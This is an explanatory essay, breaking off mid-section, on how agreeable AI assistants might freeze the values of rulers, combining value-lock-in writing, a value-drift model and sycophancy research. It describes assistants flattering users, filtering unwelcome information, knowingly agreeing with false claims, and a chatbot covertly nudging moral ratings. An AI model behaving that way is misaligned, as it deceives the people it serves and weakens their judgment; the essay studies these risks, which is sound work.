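# How AI assistants that agree with powerful people could freeze those people's values

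## What it means for values to freeze without a decision

Passive value freezing happens when a person's values stop changing because whatever used to prompt second thoughts is gone, even though nobody decided to freeze them. AI assistants could cause this in the people they serve. These assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, draft documents and increasingly carry out whole tasks. The worry is mostly about rulers, ministers and chief executives, whose values could freeze even if nobody behaves badly.

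A hypothetical prime minister takes office convinced that public order matters more than the right to protest. For ten years, she routes all her office's work through one personal AI assistant, which summarizes her briefings, sorts her mail, and drafts her letters and speeches.

A predecessor with the same conviction would have been challenged on it. Her justice minister would have argued with her and perhaps resigned. A private secretary, upset by a letter from a father whose son the police had injured at a march, would have put it on her desk. While writing a speech in defence of the police, she would have found one paragraph she could not get right. With the assistant, the current leader sees the minister's objections as four measured lines, next to the reasons her position still holds. The father's letter is one of 212 under "policing complaints". The assistant writes the speech for her,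 in her own style, and writes it well. None of this is false, but after ten years she holds the conviction she arrived with and has never had to defend it to herself.

Part of this already happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude, notes that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches.

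The prime minister is the assistant's principal, the person whose instructions and wishes it serves. The quarrel, the letter and the difficult paragraph are examples of friction, meaning the dissent, criticism, failure and surprise that lead a person to reconsider. Personalization, the assistant's adjustment to one user through memory, profiles and past conversations, makes it so good at sparing her this friction. Personalization produces a value model, the assistant's internal estimate of what its user values, based on her past behaviour.

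Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, give the value model a simple form. At each step the estimate M moves a fraction λ of the way towards the values V that the user now holds:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)·M(t) + λ·V(t)

With λ at its default of 0.1, the assistant's estimate still gives a user's old values about 35% of the weight (0.9¹⁰) ten steps after she changed her mind, even if she has held firm since. The steps don't correspond to any length of calendar time and λ is an assumption, so we can't apply the figure to a real office. The more useful result is that an estimate averaged from someone's past lags behind her when she changes. If she never changes, the estimate is exactly right, so an accurate value model is no evidence that her values haven't frozen.

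### Chosen and unchosen

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays dominant for a very long time and is hard to reverse. Much of the writing about it concerns people who want it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long run, the philosopher William MacAskill gives two examples in which someone chooses to lock in their values. In one, a religious zealot uses some future technology to give himself unshakeable certainty in his faith. In the other, a dominant world power trains an AI system to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the system, and periodically reloads the original to check that later systems have not drifted.

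But MacAskill also rejects defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave. That definition would exclude powerful people who could change their views and reshape society accordingly but won't, and he counts these among the central cases. The prime minister fits this description fairly well, since she could reconsider at any time during those ten years.

MacAskill prefers the definition of global value lock-in given by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide to lock values in. The three also tentatively suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default if technology stops producing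 surprises, people stop dying of old age, and AI systems can easily be given any goal and pursue all goals equally well. They mainly argue that lasting stability is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

One prime minister's stalled convictions are far from global value lock-in, and she may lose an election. But whether someone chose to freeze their values matters well before anything becomes permanent, because a safeguard against deliberate freezing can entirely miss the unchosen kind. A law could forbid the zealot's procedure, and his advisers could beg him not to go through with it. Neither safeguard would work for the prime minister, because no one ever proposes freezing her values and so there is nothing for her or anyone else to refuse.

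### Beliefs, policies and values

Values are distinct from beliefs and policies, so "she never changed her mind" does not mean "her values froze". Suppose the prime minister ranks order above protest, believes that foreign governments pay for the protests, and requires organisers to give three weeks' notice of a march. A decent intelligence report could quickly correct her belief, and she might cut the notice period to one week because an election is coming. Neither change would affect her ranking of order above protest. She might also come to care much more about protest but keep the three weeks because a coalition partner insists on them.

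Sharma and colleagues draw a related distinction between harm to a person's beliefs, value judgments and actions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which damages a belief. It might press them into the view that economic need should override environmental protection, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that fails to express what they think, so that their action goes wrong even though their belief and judgment are sound. Sharma and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in using "values" to mean deep guiding principles that hold across situations, rather than passing preferences. That sense also fits the prime minister's case.

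Evidence about one level does not automatically apply to another. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment on factual beliefs, in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. They also cite one on policy opinions, in which people's views shifted after they wrote with an opinionated language model. Neither experiment studied heads of government over ten years. Changes at one level can affect another. For example, somebody who learns enough about what the police did at a march may end up caring more about marches. Showing that this happens would require separate evidence about how values change.

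A sensible measure of harm can also miss freezing altogether. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic to her values, or her actions don't match her values. If the prime minister gets accurate briefings, she doesn't count as disempowered, because she knows the facts, judges by her own values and acts on them. Their paper also treats values as something each person must discover for themselves, and the prime minister has stopped discovering hers. Sharma and colleagues' privacy rules let them examine only single conversations, which could hardly show that she has stopped.

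### How good service can have this effect

An assistant that freezes someone's values by agreeing with them need not be malfunctioning. On the most common understanding, an AI system is well behaved if it is intent aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave much the same definition of intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021).

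Value alignment here means that an AI system acts on values judged good in themselves, which may differ from its principal's wishes. Other sources use the term more loosely. The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses it for an AI that acts in accordance with "my values", whoever is speaking, and in the DeepMind study it largely means fit with the user's own values. An assistant that was value aligned only in this looser sense would resist the prime minister no more than an obedient one would.

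She wanted shorter briefings, less mail and finished speeches, and she got them. Tomašev and colleagues describe the ideal of a perfectly aligned system as "a frictionless extension of human will", within safe boundaries. That is a good description of service, but the friction removed includes whatever might have made her think again.

She may also want to hear when she is wrong, as many leaders claim to. An intent-aligned assistant then has to weigh this standing wish for challenge, which she voiced once, against thousands of small requests to get on with things. A model of her values built from her behaviour will mostly reflect the small requests. One of the main disputes is whether a better assistant would weigh them differently.

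Value alignment isn't an easy solution either. Somebody has to judge which values are good, and Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-intentioned AI system risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. If an assistant quietly steered a prime minister towards better convictions, her values wouldn't be frozen, but she would have reason to object to the steering, and her voters might too.

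### Flattering, filtering and acting for the user

The assistant in the example does several things at once that can also occur separately. The most familiar is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective kinds, depending on whether the system goes along with a user's factual claims, evaluations or feelings. For the prime minister, that could mean agreeing that foreigners pay for the protests, that her justice minister has poor judgment, or that her anger at the newspapers is justified. Training is one source of sycophancy, because developers commonly tune assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

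Du and colleagues show how an AI system's flattery differs from a courtier's. A human flatterer wants something, has a place in a hierarchy, and often performs in front of others who may laugh at him. An AI system has no such stake and usually no audience, so its flattery works more like a "private mirror". A shrewd ruler can discount a courtier's praise by asking what he wants, but that question doesn't help her judge an assistant's praise. Studies that Du and colleagues review found that people warm to flattery from a computer even when they recognise it as insincere. This finding may not hold for people with long practice in spotting flatterers.

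An assistant can filter what the prime minister sees without flattering her. It could be curt with her, summarise every document correctly, and still keep the father's letter from her. Any summary leaves things out, and if the assistant chooses what to leave out based on what she has cared about before, it is likely to omit whatever might have made her care about something new.

An assistant can also act on the prime minister's behalf. In the Claude study, some users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a conversation and appeared to send the text word for word. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These were private individuals dealing with their romantic lives, but the prime minister is in a similar position when her assistant answers the father, or settles a dispute with the police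 union before she has heard how angry both sides were. People learn from failures they experience themselves, and she may not experience them if the assistant handles such matters for her. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant carries out delegated tasks according to its estimate of the user's values. The user keeps relying on it as long as that estimate matches the values she holds, regardless of how well either fits the world around them. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree with each other but both are out of date.

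These differences affect which remedies would work. Training an assistant to stop flattering would not put the letter back on the desk, and even a complete and honest summary of the union dispute would not have the same effect as sitting through it. A test of how often an assistant gives in to a mistaken user measures only the flattery.

### Why the holder's power matters

People have long complained about courtiers who flatter rulers, and both research on sycophancy and writing on value lock-in existed before there were AI assistants that could run an office. The newer idea is that a single product could flatter someone all day, as a courtier would, when that person's values shape everyone else's lives.

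When a retired teacher's values stop changing, it mostly affects his family, but a head of government's values shape the police, the budget and the schools. Other people suffer most of the harm when her values are wrong, which is one reason she may be slow to notice. Advanced AI could widen this gap. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Tom Davidson said he worries that AI systems will overtake the best humans at weapons design, persuasion and political strategy, and that a tiny group, maybe one person, could have an extreme degree of control over them. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. According to the 2023 Forethought report, a regime that automated their work with loyal AI systems would no longer face that kind of defection. MacAskill adds in his Forethought essay that death has always limited how long any one set of values lasts, and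 that future technology might remove that limit.

How much frozen values matter depends on how much power the person holds. In a working democracy, a prime minister with frozen values is a minor problem that ends when she leaves office. If she can stay in office indefinitely and needs nobody's cooperation, whether she can still change her mind affects everyone's future.

People who take the problem seriously disagree about how an assistant would affect the prime minister's values. Some think they would freeze by default, because an assistant that serves and pleases its principal removes disagreement and nothing restores it. Others expect a very capable assistant to tell its principal the truth, above all if it is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A third position is that assistants change their users' values instead of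 preserving them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a finding of this sort. The experimenters instructed a chatbot to discuss an immoral event with a participant for about five minutes and to nudge that person's rating of it towards the other end of the scale, without revealing the direction. The prime minister's assistant has no such instruction to persuade. But if ordinary assistants have a similar effect without one, she would leave office with different convictions from the ones she brought, and her values would not have frozen.

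## The case that values freeze by default

The argument that a powerful person's values would freeze by default doesn't need a villain, or even a mistake. It has five premises:

1. People mostly reconsider their values because of friction.
2. Power removes some of that friction.
3. An assistant that serves and pleases a powerful person removes much of the rest.
4. A comfortable person has little reason to go looking for friction.
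5. Nothing else moves the person's values very far.

If all five premises hold, the person's values stay about where they were when the friction stopped. The fifth premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an assistant could remove all the friction the prime minister faces and still talk her into new convictions.

"By default" means that this happens unless somebody acts to prevent it. The prime minister could still ask to see the father's letter and reconsider, but the argument is that she probably won't.

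### What friction does, and who removes it

The premise that reconsideration mostly follows friction allows for exceptions. People sometimes revise their values without anyone arguing with them, for example after reading a novel or noticing that two of their principles conflict. The premise can still hold if such cases are much rarer than those in which something went wrong first. That seems plausible, but intuition is a poor guide to how often each kind of case occurs.

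Tomašev and colleagues draw some support from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that certain experiences transform the person who has them. They infer that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from having such experiences. But transformative experiences can be happy ones, such as having a child, so Paul's argument supports the premise only if friction includes every kind of surprise. Tomašev and colleagues also cite Ronald Inglehart, who found that people who grow up with scarcity tend to favour conformity and security, while people who grow up with stability put more weight on autonomy and self-expression. In that case comfort itself changes values, but it does so during people's formative years, which a prime minister has already passed.

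Power removes friction when ministers who want promotion limit their objections, and when other people, rather than the leader, live with the results of a bad policy. But power also brings friction that people without power don't face, from opposition leaders, hostile newspapers and elections. The second premise is therefore only that power removes some friction.

If flatterers already surround a ruler, one more makes little difference, so the argument depends on the assistant removing difficulties that human staff let through. A human speechwriter could also have spared the prime minister her difficult paragraph, but he would have struggled with it himself and might have told her why. The private secretary sorted the mail to make the prime minister's life easier, but the father's letter upset the secretary, so she put it on the desk. Human staff feel some of the difficulty they remove and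 pass a little of it on to the person they serve, whereas an assistant can do the same work without being upset.

An assistant might also report bad news that officials would hide, since it has no career to protect. How much friction it removes overall therefore depends on what it was built to do and what the person it serves asks of it.

### A ruler with nothing to complain about

A ruler could make up for all this by seeking out criticism. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, is optimistic about this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He argues that secure rulers tend to become better people and that an assistant with artificial superintelligence (ASI) would flatter them only on request.

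One of Herd's critics replied that extreme comfort and safety often make people complacent. The critic thinks moral and intellectual progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people encounter more through necessity and chance than by deliberately seeking self-knowledge. A ruler who never has to do anything would need a strong desire to leave her comfort zone. The critic grants that such a desire may not be uncommon, but says that it competes with all her other desires and that slipping back into comfort is very easy.

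The obvious answer is that the ruler only has to ask her assistant once to make her wiser with as little hardship as possible, and a long reign has many idle evenings when she might do so. The critic takes Herd to be assuming a small, constant chance each day that she makes a request of this kind. If that chance stays at 1 in 10,000 per day, she has about a 97% chance of asking at least once in a century.

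If the chance instead starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year as she gets used to her life, she has only about a 7% chance of ever asking, however long she reigns. Both sets of numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Herd's side needs the ruler's curiosity to last, and the critic thinks she could lose it as she gets comfortable. The critic also points out that she might first ask for some other change to herself, which could leave her with no interest in becoming wiser.

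The critic thinks some people have used greater wealth and leisure to pursue moral progress, as somebody might have predicted centuries ago. But in the critic's view, they often did so because they felt that something was wrong with their lives, and only once entertainment and shopping no longer distracted them. A superintelligence could provide much better distractions.

The critic then imagines a three-year-old in the ruler's place. The child gets whatever it asks the AI system for, faces only the challenges it requests, and has a brain that matures only if it asks for that. The critic thinks the child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of itself, or even a fairly good one, and finds it similarly unclear whether an adult with unlimited power would end up anywhere reasonable.

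The thought experiment illustrates how much growing up depends on challenges that nobody chooses, but it is weaker as evidence about rulers. Unlike the child, who doesn't know what it is missing, a prime minister takes office with an adult's judgment and decades of experience of being wrong, so she may already know that she needs critics.

The critic concludes that the outcome would depend on the child's whims and be very hard to predict, not that the child's values would freeze. This unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that secure rulers reliably improve. But a ruler who followed her whims for centuries could end up with almost any values, which counts against the premise that nothing else changes her values much.

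### The argument as two equations

Tomašev and colleagues give the most exact version of the argument, though they model ordinary users and don't discuss rulers. Their model includes the user's values V, the assistant's value model M, and E, the values that would serve the user best under present conditions.

It helps to picture a single scale, with −1 for someone who always puts protest first and 1 for someone who always puts order first. The simulations use 60 such scales at once, 40 for values that matter across society and 20 for those of particular groups. For a single user, leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the equations are:

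dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the user's values and the value model change. In the first equation, her values move towards the value model with strength α and towards what her circumstances call for with strength w. In the second, the value model moves towards her values at rate λ.

In the model, w sets how strongly the results of holding out-of-date values push the user to change them, which makes it the closest thing to friction. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" and admit that this isn't standard usage. It measures the assistant's influence and has little to do with whether the assistant is well behaved. In the model, an assistant that keeps speaking and acting in line with the user's earlier values draws her back toward them. For example, the prime minister begins to have doubts about the police, and her assistant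 gives her an excellent speech of the kind she would have given last year.

Now let circumstances move in one direction at a constant speed v. After a while the user and the value model move at speed v as well. If she moved more slowly, she would fall further behind and her circumstances would push her harder; if she moved faster, she would catch up and they would push her less. Setting both speeds equal to v, the second equation becomes v = λ(V − M), so the gap between user and assistant is:

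V − M = v/λ

Putting this into the first equation gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and so the user's lag behind her circumstances is:

E − V = (α + λ)v/(λw)

Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), the lag would be v/w. The pull multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the combined error of user and assistant grows as α increases, so any fixed positive α makes the error larger than it would be with no pull. Their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, weakens the pull when the user falls behind.

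Their default settings are λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, with circumstances moving 0.002 per step. The table below applies the two formulas to these settings and to some variations that keep λ and v fixed. The last column gives the time the user takes to make up half the distance after circumstances jump once and then stay still.

| Learning from circumstances (w) | Assistant's pull (α) | User's lag behind circumstances | Gap between user and assistant | Steps to make up half of a jump |
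|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 139 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 276 |

The rows with w = 0.005 describe someone who learns from her circumstances a tenth as fast, as a ruler might if other people bore the consequences of her mistakes. This reading extends the model beyond what Tomašev and colleagues propose. The numbers in the table are calculations from their equations, not findings they report.

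The sheltered ruler with an assistant ends up 0.8 behind, two fifths of the length of the scale. Yet the gap between her and her assistant is 0.02 in every row, because v/λ contains neither α nor w. If she judges the assistant by how well it fits her, she will never notice a problem.

Most of her lag comes from the shelter. Cutting w raises the lag from 0.04 to 0.4, and the assistant's pull then doubles it. The pull exists only because the value model is out of date. As λ grows, M catches up with V sooner, and the factor 1 + α/λ shrinks towards 1. An assistant that registered each change of mind at once would add no lag in this model, but the sheltered ruler would still be 0.4 behind. So the case for freezing by default depends much more on w than on α, and better memory in assistants wouldn't refute it.

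### Falling behind and standing still

The ruler's values lag behind her circumstances rather than freezing. Once the lag stops growing, her values move exactly as fast as her circumstances do, but before that they can look frozen for a long time. Suppose everyone's values start out matching their circumstances, which then move 0.2 over 100 steps. The values of a person with w = 0.05 and no assistant move 0.16 in that time, while those of the sheltered ruler with an assistant move about 0.025. It is unclear whether 100 steps would last longer than a term of office.

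The large lags also occur only if circumstances keep moving in the same direction. In the simulations of gradual change, circumstances move 0.002 in a random direction at each step, which makes the target much easier to stay close to. Solving the equations for that case shows that the sheltered ruler is typically about 0.03 from her target instead of 0.8, ignoring random changes in her own values. Constant drift is a better model of long trends such as an ageing population, which Tomašev and colleagues give as an example of gradual change.

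They also consider an assistant that shapes what the user sees of the world. A share φ of what she perceives as her circumstances is really the assistant's model of her values, so she learns from (1 − φ)E + φM instead of from E. This cuts w to w(1 − φ) and raises the pull from α to α + φw. Starting from the default settings, a φ of 0.9 gives a lag of 0.98, and the lag grows without limit as φ approaches 1. The assistant that prepares the prime minister's briefings could lower w by itself, even if she had no courtiers or palace.

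However, the extension assumes the worst about those briefings. An assistant could handle every document she reads and still report accurately how the country has changed, and φ would then be near zero. People who expect a capable assistant to tell its principal the truth would dispute this assumption first.

The case of complete freezing is w = 0, where circumstances no longer reach the user at all. Tomašev and colleagues don't work out where she ends up, but it follows from their equations in two lines. Multiply the first equation by λ and the second by α, then add them. The right-hand sides cancel, so λV + αM never changes. User and assistant stop moving only when V = M, and so both settle at:

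(λV₀ + αM₀)/(λ + α)

V₀ and M₀ are the values of V and M at the moment she was cut off. E doesn't appear in the formula, so she stays where she is whatever happens in the country afterwards.

Suppose the prime minister held a position of 0.6 for years and then moved to 0.3 after seeing a march go badly. When circumstances stop affecting her position, her assistant still estimates it at 0.6. If α and λ are both 0.1, her position and the estimate converge at 0.45, which reverses half of her change of mind. If α is 0.5 instead, they converge at 0.55, which reverses five sixths of it. If she hadn't recently changed her mind, V₀ and M₀ would be equal and her position would stay the same.

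This result leaves out a term from the full model. The simulated users also explore, so their values change a little at random at every step. With w = 0 nothing corrects these changes, and they add up. Over 10,000 steps, the length of a standard run, exploration of the default size would typically move a user about 0.77 from her starting point without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.1 would roughly halve that, to about 0.39. So the claim that values freeze isn't quite true of the full model. Values keep changing at random but stop responding to the world, which is still bad.

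### Sudden changes and misplaced trust

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in what circumstances call for, like those a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis might cause. In one experiment they moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until the population's average utility, their measure of how well people's values serve them, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took significantly longer as α rose. When they also varied λ, recovery times rose sharply where the pull was strong (α above 0.25) and the value model was stale (λ below 0.1).

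A smaller experiment used an extreme shock of 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. The population with α = 0.1 fell far behind but recovered quickly. The population with α = 0.5 was still far behind at the end, and its members kept using their assistants heavily throughout.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this second population as trapped, but it might only be slow to catch up. They also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually fade as long as w and the other parameters are above zero. With w at its default, the equations imply that this population still has about a third of the distance to cover after the 120 steps that follow the shock, compared with about 6% under the weaker pull. A longer run would show it still catching up.

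The heavy use is the trust trap at work. In the equations, the chance P that a user relies on her assistant depends only on the gap between them:

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²)

With γ at its default of 5 and a gap of 0.02, P is 99.8% in every row of the table. Under their utility formula, an ordinary user with α = 0.1 gets about 98% of the best possible result in the same rows, while the sheltered ruler gets about 26%. She relies on the assistant exactly as much as before, even though she gets far less out of her circumstances.

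In practice, a prime minister whose policies kept failing might start to blame her briefings, a possibility the formula leaves out. But a ruler has more people to blame than most users do. She could blame her ministers or foreign governments and keep trusting the AI assistant that always seems to understand her.

Tomašev and colleagues represent sycophancy with an index s between 0 and 1, which shrinks the mismatch the user perceives by replacing γ with γ(1 − s). At the default λ, sycophancy changes almost nothing because the user already relies on the assistant nearly all the time. It matters when the assistant learns slowly, as with λ = 0.005, where the gap grows to 0.4. An undeceived user would then rely on the assistant about 45% of the time, compared with about 92% when s = 0.9.

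This narrow kind of sycophancy hides from the user that the assistant no longer knows her well, whereas the prime minister's assistant knows her very well and agrees with her too much. That kind of agreement would appear in the model as a lower w or a higher φ. The equations also omit part of the loop that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which trust leads to use and use leads to influence. They hold α constant, so an assistant that a user had nearly given up would still influence her as strongly as before. The sycophancy index affects how much work she delegates but not her values.

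All of these results concern simulated people. The standard simulation has 1,000 identical pairs of users and assistants, with assumed settings and no births, deaths or officeholders. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people don't always change their minds in the smooth, proportional way the equations require; some respond to pressure by holding their views more firmly. The model can show that the premises are consistent and which of them matter most. Only experiments on users can establish whether an agreeable assistant really lowers w.

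### When circumstances follow the ruler

An ordinary user has to adapt to her society, but a ruler can make society adapt to her. Tomašev and colleagues have an extension that comes close to this, in which institutions gradually move towards the population's average values at a rate κ while outside forces push circumstances along at speed v. Everything then settles at a slower common speed:

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

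The term "double stagnation" describes a cycle in which people whose assistants hold them back also hold back their institutions, which then give them less reason to change.

Replacing the population's average with the values of one ruler gives a rough picture of a country that follows its leader. They don't make this substitution either. For example, if κ = 0.05 and the ruler is as exposed as an ordinary user but has no assistant, everything moves at half the outside speed. An assistant at α = 0.1 reduces this to a third, and sheltering her as well, with w = 0.005, reduces it to one twenty-first.

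This is much closer to freezing than a steady lag is, because her values have almost stopped changing. It would also be harder to notice, because anyone who checked whether the prime minister was in touch with her country would find that she was. Her lag behind her circumstances is only about 0.04, the same as the table shows for a person with ordinary exposure and no assistant, because her circumstances have stopped moving away from her.

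Tomašev and colleagues also consider networks in which a few people have most of the influence. When the value models of 10% of the population go stale in an ordinary random network, the whole population tracks its circumstances about 10% worse. The damage is much greater when the affected people are the most connected members of an unequal network. Influence here means only that other people's values drift towards yours. It doesn't include the power to give orders, so the result applies to a popular broadcaster as well as to a head of government.

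A ruler's frozen values can still be good ones. E stands for the values that present conditions reward, which can include cruelty. If a country were sliding towards repression, a prime minister who kept defending the right to protest would be badly adapted in the model's terms, and her assistant's pull towards her old convictions would do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the erosion of human rights protections as their example. If a country follows its ruler, much would depend on which convictions she happened to hold when the friction stopped.

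## The case that a capable assistant would tell a ruler the truth

Courtiers mislead a ruler because they fear her and compete for her favour. A superintelligent assistant would have no career or family to protect, and Seth Herd thinks this would change how absolute power affects people. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he imagines a ruler who controls the world's only superintelligence, has no rivals left and can stay in power as long as she likes. He expects her values to keep changing, mostly for the better.

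Herd accepts that powerful people have often done terrible things, but he blames the struggle for power more than power itself. A king who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and everyone he loved, so he had good reason to treat criticism as a threat, and his advisers had good reason to keep it from him. Herd suspects that false beliefs caused many of the deaths under dictatorships, possibly a large majority. He roughly estimates that famines from bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though this depends on how one counts deaths that rulers didn't want but were willing to accept.

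Herd thinks a superintelligence would clear up the ruler's false beliefs, because it wouldn't flatter anyone by accident. An AI system that can out-plan every human has to be very good at separating truth from imagination. If it flattered its principal without noticing, it would lack self-knowledge, which Herd considers a weakness that further improvements would probably fix. The ruler would then have to ask for any flattery that remained, by telling the assistant something like "soften your framings". She would remember asking, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing.

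The argument also depends on the ruler's security. Nobody can hurt her, but people can still call her a tyrant or a buffoon, and Herd thinks she will almost certainly ask her assistant whether they have a point. He believes that circumstances shape character more than we usually assume, so a person who feels safe and has an honest adviser should be able to hear criticism and grow from it. He says the psychological literature supports this only indirectly, since nobody has ever held power this secure.

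### The forecast and its author's doubts

Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes from one such ruler at 90–99%. By "good" he means a future that both the people living in it and the most thoughtful people alive today would approve of. He puts the chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible at 1–10%. He thinks the long-run outcome depends less on the ruler's starting values than on decades or centuries of reflection. He expects most people who reflect for that long to end up caring about everyone's wellbeing and freedom, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

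But much of the forecast doesn't require the ruler's values to change. Herd argues that Russian nobles kept their serfs in misery mainly because freeing them would have been expensive. With a superintelligence to do the work, a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost. He says, in reply to a commenter who accused him of wishful thinking, that a good future on average only requires a ruler with more empathy than sadism. Someone could accept that and still think her values would freeze. Her subjects would be well fed and comfortable, but if she thought protest was a nuisance, she might go on thinking so for centuries.

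The evidence also seems too weak to support the numbers. Herd calls his guesses unreliable and says he has spent limited time on the subject. Everything he knows about Russian serfdom, his longest historical example, comes from asking two AI models.

Herd's reservations bring him quite close to the people who expect freezing by default. He says that current AI is highly sycophantic and will remain so in the near future, and that the problem is inherent in how developers train AI to be useful. He expects sycophancy to shrink before AI systems can take over the world. Even then, he grants that leaders collect human sycophants, whom an objective assistant would only partly offset, and that people tend to double down on bad decisions. People also avoid those who raise painful questions, and he thinks this will lead them to explicitly tell their assistants to flatter them. For these reasons he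 considers "loose lock-in" plausible in the short term.

That last admission is hard to reconcile with his main argument that asking for flattery is an act of weakness, unlikely from the sort of person who seizes control. Perhaps he means that rulers will ask for flattery at first and later outgrow it. If so, he needs to explain why they would.

Herd's forecast doesn't cover the prime minister, because she has elections to fight and her assistant falls well short of superintelligence. But if someone like her later gained control of a superintelligence, she would bring habits formed over years of using assistants that Herd expects to be sycophantic.

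Herd also thinks it would be safer not to build such systems until people understand them better and have better plans. He defends concentrated power because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving a great many people AI that can design new weapons and build even more powerful AI.

### From a capable assistant to a changed mind

An assistant's intelligence can change a ruler's values only if the assistant knows the truth, it volunteers that truth or the ruler asks for it, and what she hears moves her. Greater capability directly helps only with knowing the truth.

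Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant knows an uncomfortable truth and has a 30% chance of raising it. If it doesn't, the ruler has a 50% chance of asking, so she hears the truth 65% of the time. If hearing it changes her mind in 40% of cases, she changes her mind 26% of the time overall. If the assistant had only a 90% chance of knowing the truth, that figure would be 23%, so perfect knowledge adds very little. Doubling the chance that the assistant speaks up would raise the figure from 26% to 32%.

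Herd would probably reply that these odds apply to a single occasion, and that a secure ruler has centuries of occasions. But comfort could lower the odds over time, as Herd's critic warned.

Even the first step is less secure for values than for facts. A superintelligence would presumably notice if the prime minister wrongly believed that foreign governments pay for the protests. It is less clear that there is any truth about whether order matters more than protest. Herd says he isn't claiming moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He relies instead on where human drives and logic would lead a person who reflected for long enough. An assistant could perhaps predict this for the prime minister, but there may be no single answer, because her convictions might depend on whether she heard the injured son's story or the police chief's first.

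### Whether the assistant speaks up

Herd's argument about self-knowledge rules out an assistant that flatters without registering that it is doing so. But an assistant could still agree with a statement that its internal workings mark as false, and some current systems already do this.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models whose inner workings are open to researchers. He gave them trivia questions with a user's right or wrong opinion about the answer, and separately gave them true and false statements to evaluate. He then identified the attention heads (small components that pass information between parts of a text) that responded most to the difference between correct and incorrect in each task. Typically about two thirds of these heads were the same in both tasks, even though the questions and statements shared no content.

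When Pandey silenced the shared heads in one small model, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Silencing the heads was less informative in the largest models, where other components may do the same job. All of these tests used single exchanges about trivia, so we can't infer from them how an assistant would treat a head of government over ten years. But they show that an AI system can have the information it needs to correct someone and still agree with her.

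The results also suggest that models process contested opinions differently from factual errors. When the models agreed or disagreed with claims that have no factual answer, many of the same attention heads were active, but the signal they produced was almost unrelated to the one for factual error. An assistant with a reliable internal signal for false statements may have nothing similar for bad values.

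Later training can change how often a model speaks up, even when the base model stays the same. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models with 70 billion parameters share a base and differ only in later training. Pandey found that the older one agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the newer model's score on an honesty test from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting its internal activity as it answered. The test, from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not follow the same pattern. Still, the results are consistent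 with honesty depending on how developers train a system as well as on how much it knows.

Herd could answer that a loyal superintelligence would have no reason to knowingly flatter its principal, because false beliefs ruin plans. If the prime minister's policing bill is going to fail, an assistant trying to do what she wants should warn her. This answer works well for facts that affect her plans, but less well for the father's letter. The bill might pass whether or not she reads the letter, and an assistant that serves her present values doesn't set them back by leaving them unchallenged. It would give her honest advice on how to reach her goals but say very little about whether to keep them.

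A developer could build an assistant that does raise such questions. One proposal in Robert Wiblin's interview with William MacAskill is to train AI systems to help users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others. Somebody would have to choose to do this, and a ruler who controlled the system could undo it.

### Whether the ruler asks

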